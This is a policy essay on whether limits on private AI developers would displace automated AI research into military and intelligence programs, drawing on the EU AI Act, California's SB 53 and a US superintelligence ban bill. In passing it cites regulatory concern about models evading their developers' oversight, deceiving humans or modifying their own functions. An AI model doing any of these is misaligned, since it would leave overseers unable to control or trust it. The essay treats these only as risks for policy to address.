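# Whether limits on private AI developers would push automated AI research into state security programs

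## The objection and what must be true for it to hold

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now use those models for much of the work of building the next ones. Some executives, researchers, campaigners and legislators want rules that would slow this practice, keep people in charge of it, or forbid it. Most of the proposals address companies. A government that restricts them could still do the same work in its own laboratories, pay a contractor to do it in secret, or take the companies over. One objection is therefore that limits on companies would leave the most dangerous research to military and intelligence agencies, and might push it toward them.

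Automated AI research differs from autonomous successor training, though writers often call both "recursive self-improvement". In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the research and engineering, while people set the goals or review the results. In autonomous successor training, an AI system designs and trains a more capable system and no human approves the main steps. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean a model building its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of his views, quotes him calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks models cannot do this yet but may in the near future.

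### How far the companies have got

By its own measurements, Anthropic is well into automated AI research but has not reached autonomous successor training. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to the same write-up. Claude also now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, according to a list of complaints that the critic Nathan Calvin put to Amodei, which the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A model can write most of the code while a person still decides what to build, as the gap between these figures suggests.

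Other companies have mostly given descriptions rather than percentages. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September 2026 that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI said, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that acceleration may at some point be so high that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Amodei says that AI has already been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but think it less clear how much that would speed up capabilities or how severe the risks would be.

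### The limits people have proposed

A civilian limit is a legal rule that restricts what companies or non-government researchers may develop. The 2026 proposals differ greatly in severity, which matters because a firm or ministry has little reason to go to great trouble to escape a mild rule.

Requiring human sign-off is about the mildest limit. Developers could keep using AI systems for research, but a person would have to approve the main steps, so the rule would forbid autonomous successor training and little else. Amodei (2026) makes a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, asking Congress for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, for 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except in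 safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself.

Coordinated pacing is broader and vaguer. In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, they want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (Fortune, 2026), and they did not ask for a limit to start on any date. The request as worded neither mentions government programs nor exempts them.

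Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with a three-step plan. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

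A pause means halting, at least for a time. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development" and threatened Senate action if they refused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try hard for an international deal. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that a single company could adopt on its own terms. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody followed.

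A ban is the most severe limit. One form would forbid AI that develops new AI. Another would forbid the end product, AI that outperforms humanity, and the title of a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reflects that aim. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for an international prohibition on superintelligence, with mutual verification, to prevent "any actor in the world" from building it.

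### Five claims in a chain

Spelled out, the objection is a chain, and its strong form needs every link:

1. The limits bind companies.
2. State security programs are exempt. (A state security program is work that a defense, intelligence or nuclear-weapons agency runs or pays for, in its own laboratories or through a contractor.)
3. The state wants the capability.
4. The state has the people, the computing power and the money to get it.
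5. The state's program would be more dangerous than the companies' work, or less accountable.

Critics who have publicly endorsed parts of this argument tend to defend only one or two of its steps.

Some proposals plainly bind only companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", and Diario TI reports that his law would apply only to frontier companies. Leahy and Alfour's prohibition, however, is meant to bind states as well. Whether a state program is exempt depends on the text of the law. A law can exempt the state explicitly, through a national-security exclusion that takes military, defense or intelligence activity out of its scope, or implicitly, by defining the regulated party as a commercial developer, which excludes government laboratories.

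There is good evidence that the American state wants powerful AI. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a memorandum, signed by the Secretary of Defense on January 9, 2026, that ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force and had a classified annex. After Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said winning the AI race was probably one of the country's most important tasks and called it a race the United States could not lose. President Trump shares the Pentagon's position, according to a Politico report relayed by the Hungarian newspaper Népszava in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

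But wanting AI for war is different from wanting to automate AI research. The memorandum, as quoted by Singh, requires system designs that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", which suggests the Pentagon expects private suppliers to keep improving their products. If so, a limit that slowed those suppliers would make the Pentagon choose between waiting and doing the research itself, and the quoted line doesn't show which it would choose.

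State capacity looks like the weakest link in the chain, at least if the state has to build a program from nothing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 article, describes the leading labs as embedded in cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and competition for researchers. It argues that a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power, and the same reasoning applies to other countries. The design of the limit also matters, because under Irving's kind of pause the researchers stay on the company's payroll doing other work, which leaves no crowd of idle experts for a ministry to hire. But a state that lacks researchers can pay the company that employs them, which mostly removes the capacity problem.

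Named people have argued for and against the claim that state work would be worse. Senator Richard Blumenthal, answering Meink, said that the danger of a runaway AI applies to the Pentagon as much as to any other organization, and that the Pentagon could assess the risks well but had so far avoided the responsibility. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, distrusts officials more generally. He told Amodei's readers that the plan has a single point of failure, the regulator, and that Amodei gives no thought to aligning the people who would hold the kill switch. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attacks an argument he thinks returns with every major technology, that the technology "must be centrally managed, or potentially even owned by the government". Le Pogam and Thierer oppose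 state power over AI in general rather than classified research programs in particular, so their arguments support the claim about state work only by extension.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for the opposite conclusion. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". But he is also critical of the security agencies. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) describes the industry as a dangerous enterprise "embedding itself within the Security State" and rules out any bailout of its owners. He wants expropriation partly because he thinks the merger that the objection predicts is already happening under private ownership.

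Leahy and Alfour offer the best support for the idea that a state program might be more careful, though they do not ask for state ownership. AI companies publish key techniques, sell access to their best models to almost anyone, and do not require the security clearances that weapons contractors do. A defense laboratory would at least guard its secrets. But protecting a model from theft does not stop it from misbehaving, and secrecy makes the public scrutiny that Blumenthal wants harder. One could also argue that having fewer developers would reduce the chances of a disastrous mistake, though it would sharpen the race between governments.

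### Three versions, and a test of cause

People who state the objection often slide between three versions of it.

The modest version of the objection is that there is an exemption gap, meaning that a state security program may lawfully do things a company may not, whether or not any program does them. The first two links in the argument are enough to establish this gap, and a lawyer can do so by reading the statute.

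Displacement is a stronger charge. It means that limits on companies moved work into a state security program that would not otherwise have done it. A critic therefore has to show both that the state does the work and that the limits caused it to do so.

In the third version, the state takes control of the companies themselves. This needs no exemption, since a government that commands a lab can write its rules. The takeover may also have a cause other than legal limits. The Cairo Review makes this argument about Anthropic, which withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. By arguing that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary launch, a company "has already conceded the central premise behind state control". Political scientists would recognize this as the first step of securitization, in which someone presents an issue as a threat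 to survival so that an audience accepts emergency measures. On this account, the company's warning leads the state to step in, and a legal limit may make no difference.

All three versions face the same counterfactual test: what would the state have done without the limit? Some notation shows how much hangs on the answer. Let $S_0$ be the automated AI research a state would do if companies were free, and $S_1$ the amount it would do if they were limited. Displacement is $D = S_1 - S_0$. Let $\Delta C$ be the company research that the limit stops, and let $h_s$ and $h_c$ be the danger of one unit of state work and one unit of company work. The limit does net harm only if

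$$h_s D > h_c \Delta C.$$

If a fifth of the stopped research reappears in classified laboratories, the limit makes matters worse only if state research is more than five times as dangerous, per unit, as the private research that was stopped. If none of it reappears, the limit cannot make matters worse by this route, however reckless the state is. The research the state would have done anyway, $S_0$, cancels out of the inequality. It is a reason to call the limit incomplete, and perhaps to extend it, but not to drop it.

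The inequality assumes that danger grows in proportion to the amount of work, which may be wrong. If a single run of autonomous successor training could cause a catastrophe, one exempt program is enough to cause one, and the exemption gap is serious even if no work is displaced. Leahy and Alfour reason this way about superintelligence. They ask for a wider prohibition because a narrow one would leave someone free to build it.

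In practice, testing for displacement means checking whether the state's work began before the limit and whether officials give the limit as their reason. An exemption answers neither question, because it shows only that the work is permitted. The Pentagon memorandum predates the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by more than six months and Amodei's first essay by about eight, so the interest in AI it records cannot be a reaction to either. Meink did speak after Amodei called for a slowdown, but that call was not a limit, and Meink described a race already under way. The memorandum and Meink's remarks are evidence that the state wants AI, but not that limits on private developers pushed research into state programs.

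### From purchase contract to ownership

State involvement comes in degrees, and a program can meet the definition of a state security program even if the state owns none of it. At the lowest degree, the government is a customer. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

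The article describes stages of escalation beyond purchase. The government first gains visibility through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then gains a say over particular releases or training runs. Fortune reports, for example, that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Next comes operational integration, with classified development streams, secure facilities and priority access to hardware and power. The government could also take partial ownership, as Washington has already done with the chipmaker Intel. The last stage is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or direct command. The Cairo Review expects this only after the earlier stages disappoint or a crisis strikes, but thinks "soft nationalization", control without ownership, is already under way.

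The stage of operational integration matters most for displacement. Under a classified contract, a company could do research that the law forbids it to do for itself, using the same engineers and machines, without being nationalized.

The Cairo Review also names four events that could move Washington further along, which are a model crossing a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. A law limiting companies is not on the list. The closest thing the article mentions is a lab's own admission that general release of its model would be unsafe, which it treats as strengthening the first event. Some limits might make these events less likely. A waiting period would delay models from crossing thresholds, and evaluators inside the companies would make regulators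 less likely to learn of a major advance too late, provided the evaluators tell the government what they see.

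## The European Union's AI Act and its exclusion for military and national-security uses

The second step in the argument is that state security programs are exempt. European legislators wrote such an exemption into a binding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. The Act is based on EU product-safety law, so most of its duties begin when someone supplies a product or starts using one. These duties fall mainly on the "provider", who develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and on the "deployer", who uses a system under its own authority. A public agency can be either.

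The Act also distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots, from general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their products. Different duties apply to the two, and much of the uncertainty about defense work comes from this distinction.

### Paragraph 3 and the word "exclusively"

Article 2 sets the scope of the Act, and its third paragraph contains a three-part national-security exclusion. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. Second, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, again whatever type of entity supplies or uses them. Third, it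 does not apply to systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

The words about the type of entity matter most for the objection, because a defense contractor gets the same exemption as a ministry. A state security program that runs through a private company can therefore escape the rules on AI systems just as a government laboratory can. ECNL (2022), a civil-society organization commenting on an earlier draft, asked whether the rules would cover systems that firms build for military buyers on their own initiative. The final wording seems to exempt such systems, since the exemption depends on the purpose for which the firm supplies them and not on who ordered them.

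"Exclusively" pulls the other way. The legislators explained how in Recital 24, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. The mixed cases come out like this:

| Situation | The provider | The user |
|---|---|---|
| A firm builds a system only for an army | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A firm supplies one system to an army and to the police | Must comply | The army's military use stays outside |
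| An army adopts a system that a firm sells for civilian use | Must comply for the civilian product | The army's military use stays outside |
| A police force or aid agency starts using a military system | Outside the Act until then | The new user must make sure the system complies |

The exclusion depends on how an AI system is used. A commercial product remains subject to the Act even if its developer also sells it to an army, but buying it does not make the army subject to the Act.

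The AI Act's national-security exclusion does not cover police work or public security, and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), expects the boundary to cause problems. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security by reference to the essential functions of the state and to threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilize a country. Its definition of public security refers to much the same interests, but threats to national security are grave and either present or foreseeable, while risks to public security are general and permanent. A developer bringing a system to market can hardly know which kind of threat its customers will face in two years.

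The word "exclusively" would also limit the exemption for a state AI laboratory. Governments often justify large research programs by economic growth as well as security. A laboratory that supplied its systems for both purposes would lose the exemption for civilian uses and would have to comply with the Act as a provider.

### One model, two kinds of customer

The second and third parts of paragraph 3 mention only AI systems. Paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article mention "AI systems or AI models", and paragraph 1 lists general-purpose models separately. The omission of models from those parts of paragraph 3 therefore appears deliberate, which suggests that a general-purpose model is not exempt from the Act merely because its customer is an army.

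The first part of Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security in general terms and is not limited to AI systems. If a defense ministry commissioned a company to train a model, the company would have a good argument that this part covers the work. A company that trained a model on its own initiative and then offered it to ministries would have a weaker argument, because no state had entrusted it with a task.

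The other reason is that the duties on models begin only when a provider places the model on the EU market, and it is debatable whether delivery to a single ministry counts. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure, which is how a ministry that wanted a model on its own secure servers would receive it. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An excluded military system is still put into service, so on a literal reading the Act would cover a provider's own model inside it, even though the system itself is exempt. A court might well refuse to go that far, given how firmly the member states reserved this field for themselves.

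The law is clearer for a company that trains one model and sells it to both civilian and defense customers. Releasing the model to civilian customers makes the company its provider, and a provider's duties apply to the model rather than to each sale. An army's intelligence-analysis system built on the model is outside the Act, but the company must still meet its duties for the model.

To fall outside the Act, the company would have to train a separate model for defense alone. How separate it must be is unclear. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model. A light classified adaptation would probably leave the company with one regulated model. A heavy one might create a second model that only the ministry receives, which would have the best claim to be outside the Act.

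*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the military use of commercial foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), says military AI may need to be insulated from these models because the personal data in their training sets undermines efforts to stop the technology from spreading. The paper is about proliferation, not avoiding regulation, but a government that followed its advice would end up commissioning defense-only models, which the exclusion fits best.

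### What the rules reach before release

Articles 51 to 55 set out the duties of providers of general-purpose models, which include keeping technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due during training. They must also evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

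A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet these duties. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the parts that bear on automated AI research. Signatories treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They report how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models, and how they intend to use other AI systems to develop it further over the next six months. They assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle" and continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This last commitment is the closest the European rules come to a civilian limit on automated AI research, although the company itself is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

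All of this assumes that the Act covers the model in question, but it is unclear whether the Act covers models that only the developer's staff use. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, expressly mentions internal use. Companies often use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

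Pistillo leans toward the view that the Act covers internal use. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among the ways of placing a model on the market. To automate research, a company also has to connect the model to code, computing power and tools. This makes the model part of a system, and under Recital 97 it then counts as being on the market.

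The contrary argument starts from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 also makes an exception for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose model writes most of its production code, as Anthropic's does, would struggle to argue that this process is not essential to its product.

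The Act also has two research exemptions, which are open to companies as well as governments. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A frontier developer might claim that a model built to automate AI research qualifies. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, and any other AI system used for research stays under the Act.

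The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH eases its rules for scientific work done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats pilot plants and the scaling-up of production as product-oriented. Applied to AI, this test would depend on scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study it, or trying to reverse-engineer a network's computations, would count as scientific research. Making better use of graphics chips, or using reinforcement learning to patch weaknesses in current systems, would count as product-oriented. Much of the research that frontier developers automate is product-oriented.

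The analogy is loose, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. If courts preferred the GDPR's approach, companies would also gain a large exemption. A public laboratory that trained a model purely for science could already use paragraph 6 without citing security.

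Paragraph 8 excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone markets it or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers planning, the main training run and later tuning of the model, or only some of these. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle duties in the Code. On one reading, training alone triggers no duties, but a company that later releases the model must have managed the risks during development, and so has to start early.

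On that reading, a company could train a model, never deploy it even internally, and have no obligations under the Act. Autonomous successor training would not meet the no-deployment condition for long, because the parent model has to run to design and train its successor, and running it inside the company is a form of internal deployment.

The Act's territorial limits leave a bigger gap than its military exclusion. The Act applies only when there is some connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system or receive its output. An American company that automated its research in California and kept the results there until release would have a good case that the Act did not apply to the internal work, even if no defense ministry were involved.

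So the exemption gap in Europe is real but modest. The Act requires evaluations, reports and a judgment about risk, which a state security program can avoid, but it does not forbid a company to automate its research or even to let a model train its successor. The gap matters for accountability, since nobody outside the state program need learn what the model can do. It matters less for displacement, because the company research that the limit stops ($\Delta C$ in the displacement test) is close to zero, so there is little for a state to take over.

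### Why the exclusion exists, and the Court's objection

The legal basis for the exclusion is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. In Recital 24, the legislators cited this article to justify excluding both military and national-security uses, and they gave a further reason for each. They considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI, including systems involved in the use of lethal force. For national security, they cited the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already govern them.

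The political reason for the exclusion is that member governments wanted it. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems for exclusively military purposes, and the governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, pressed to exclude national-security uses as well. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, Parliament adopted its own on June 14, 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on December 9, 2023, according to European Sources Online. According to the *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French-language study, the result clearly followed the Council's position, though the Act may still have some effect on defense.

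The governments also disagreed with the Court of Justice about the scope of the national-security exception. In October 2020 the Court ruled on laws requiring telecoms companies to retain their customers' data, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group. Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as confining the exception to purely governmental activity. On this reading, EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private firms in a field that EU law touches, even if the purpose is national security. The Court took the same approach on the same day in Privacy International, a case about British intelligence agencies obtaining communications data in bulk from telecoms operators.

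Governments responded in 2021 by proposing an exception for both public and private bodies in a planned regulation on electronic privacy. That regulation stalled, but almost the same wording ended up in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with the case law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation, and that a future ruling could make the exclusion conform to it.

If she is right, the objection is considerably weaker. A government laboratory would stay exempt, but a private contractor might not, and she notes that security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop such systems without industry. Closing the contractor route would therefore remove most of the exemption's practical value, although any state able to do the work alone could still use it.

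The rulings may not reach that far. The 2020 cases concerned firms that a state had compelled to hand over or keep data, whereas a company that trains a model under a defense contract has agreed to do so. The Court was also interpreting an older directive whose scope clause did not mention private entities. The legislators addressed the point directly in the AI Act, so it is easier to argue that they may choose how far their own regulation extends. Data-protection law would still apply to a contractor that handled personal data from the EU, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system may train another.

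The Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, also has a national-security exception, in Article 3. Vogiatzoglou finds this exception particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such exclusion. The drafters tried to compensate by reminding states of their existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those obligations would constrain a state that used AI to spy on its citizens, but would barely constrain one that used AI to design a better model.

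English-language summaries of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, describe an exemption for AI used only for defense or national security. California's frontier AI law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and Chinese AI rules also have scope clauses.

### Critics, defenders and the evidence on displacement

European critics of the exclusion are mostly worried about surveillance. Vogiatzoglou reports heavy criticism from ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Critics fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover areas such as border management, and she cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent. These complaints lend the displacement claim little support, because an agency can abuse a surveillance tool without doing any AI research.

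*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) makes a broader criticism, treating unregulated military AI as a source of geopolitical risk. It considers a later amendment to cover military AI unlikely and suggests using the Act's risk categories as a guide for a separate European agreement on military AI.

In Recital 24, the legislators justify excluding military AI partly on the ground that a better legal framework exists elsewhere. This argument is fairly strong for weapons, since a large body of international law already governs the use of force. It is much weaker for automated AI research, for which hardly any framework exists. The laws of war limit what an army may attack and how, but they contain no specific rule about how a state trains a model or how much of the training it may leave to another model.

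Vogiatzoglou offers an argument but no data on whether work has actually moved. A developer serving both security agencies and ordinary customers would need at least two versions of its system, one that complied with the Act and one that did not. Since the Act's requirements are basic and already have many exceptions for law enforcement, she doubts that building only for the excluded uses would be profitable. She adds that useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and then moves into military systems, the opposite direction from displacement. She suspects that the exclusion may be more a "power play" than something agencies use in practice.

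She names no developer that has moved a project to benefit from the exclusion. But she was writing in December 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models did not begin to apply until August 2025, so her article could not have recorded a response to them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, changed Article 2's paragraphs on product law and data protection but left paragraphs 3, 6 and 8 as they were. The scope of the state's exemption has therefore not changed since the Act began. The exemption comes from a treaty and a dispute about telecoms data, both older than any limit on AI companies.

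A defense-only model would be good evidence of displacement if its developer or ministry cited the AI Act as the reason for building it separately. Such a project might well be classified, so the lack of a public example proves little. Complying with the Act costs a frontier developer far less than training a second frontier model, which is a better reason to doubt displacement in Europe.

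## United States frontier AI laws and the bill to ban superintelligence

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European AI Act. States have passed the existing rules for frontier developers, while Congress has only bills, including one that would ban superintelligence. European legislators had to write an exclusion for military work into their law, but American drafters can exempt the Pentagon without mentioning it, because older legal doctrines tend to keep general rules from binding the federal government.

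### California's law and its counterparts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Other covered developers must provide what a California Assembly committee analysis calls "a less stringent transparency report". A federal laboratory is funded by appropriations and sells almost nothing, so the revenue test alone would probably exempt it from the heavier duties.

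Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

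SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so the framework must address the risks of a company using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The summaries are due every three months by default.

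SB 53 covers automated AI research, because a model that does research inside a company is in internal use, but the law doesn't restrict that research. A developer could let a model design and train its successor without breaking the law if the developer assessed the risk and followed its own framework. ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient", but credits the law with holding developers legally accountable to their own commitments. A company that promised in its framework to stop at some level of automation would therefore risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it carried on. However, it could change the promise if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

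Two clauses in SB 53 concern the federal government. The first excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature added this exclusion by amendment, along with exemptions for publicly available information and for losses in the value of shares. If the Army used a commercial model to plan a lawful strike that killed sixty people, the developer would not have had to treat that outcome as a catastrophic risk, though it would have had to consider the chance that the same model might escape control in its own laboratory.

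The exclusion is narrower than Europe's because it covers the government's activity but does not mention anyone working on the government's behalf. A company that trained a model under a Pentagon contract could argue that its work was federal activity, but the more natural reading is that the research would still count as the company's own activity.

The second clause would help such a company more. Under it, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. A classified contract that forbade the company to disclose anything about a model would override the duty to send California a summary of that model's risks. The law would still cover the company's other models. A federal agency can therefore widen the exemption through the terms it writes into a contract.

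New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In June 2025, the legislature passed a stricter version that would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's transparency approach. The act probably also treats internal use and federal activity much as California's law does, though the texts are not identical. Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315. Either state's provisions on federal activity matter less than one might expect, because no state could bind a federal program.

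### Why a state cannot bind a federal program

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law override state law, and the Supreme Court has derived from it a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity. Under this doctrine, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or those who deal with it. In Johnson v. Maryland (1920), the Court held that Maryland could not punish the driver of a Post Office truck for lacking a state license. A California rule requiring the National Security Agency to seek state approval before training a model would fail for the same reason.

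Congress can waive the immunity, but courts require it to do so clearly. In Hancock v. Train (1976), Kentucky wanted federal installations, including Army bases, to get state air-pollution permits. The federal Clean Air Act already obliged those installations to comply with state requirements on pollution, but the Court decided that this wording was not clear enough to cover permits. Congress had to amend the act the following year to cover them.

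United States v. Washington (2022) concerned contractors, who matter more here because a security agency would probably need them to build a frontier model. Contractors employ most of the people cleaning up Hanford, a site in Washington State where the federal government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 2018 the state made it easier for these workers to claim compensation by presuming that certain illnesses came from their work. The law covered only federal contractors' workers at Hanford. A unanimous Court struck it down because it singled out the federal government for costs that other employers didn't bear. Washington relied on a federal statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal projects, but the Court held that the statute didn't clearly permit discriminatory laws.

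The ruling leaves states with some power over federal contractors. A state can usually apply a neutral law to them, just as it does to their competitors. SB 53 is neutral in this sense because it covers every developer above the thresholds. A Pentagon contract exempts a company only where the contract clause applies.

A state ban would be harder to defend in court than a state reporting rule. California tried to phase out privately run detention centers, including those that hold immigrants for the federal government. In GEO Group v. Newsom (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states concluded that the law probably violated the Supremacy Clause, because it would have given California a veto over how the federal government carried out detention. A state law that forbade a contractor to train a model for the Pentagon would be open to the same objection.

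So state legislators cannot close the gap. Critics who say a Californian bill leaves the Pentagon free are right, and redrafting the bill would not change that. This matters little for the laws states have passed so far, because they, much like the EU's AI Act, stop almost no research.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

Congress, by contrast, can bind federal agencies. The strictest bill before it is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which cover different things.

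The bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also lists acquiring and distributing it. The sponsors changed the definition shortly before they introduced the bill. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains. The press release for the introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The change matters because someone could plausibly argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, while fewer would claim that they exceed people in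 most.

The pause would cover advanced AI systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or shut down.

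Casar says the bill also covers automated AI research and would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The provisions that the press describes only partly support this claim. The closest is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which includes the ability to deceive humans and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Roll Call relays Casar's description of this as a ban on systems with those characteristics, but Stan, working from the official summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. On Stan's account, the department would decide how to respond, whereas a ban would take effect automatically.

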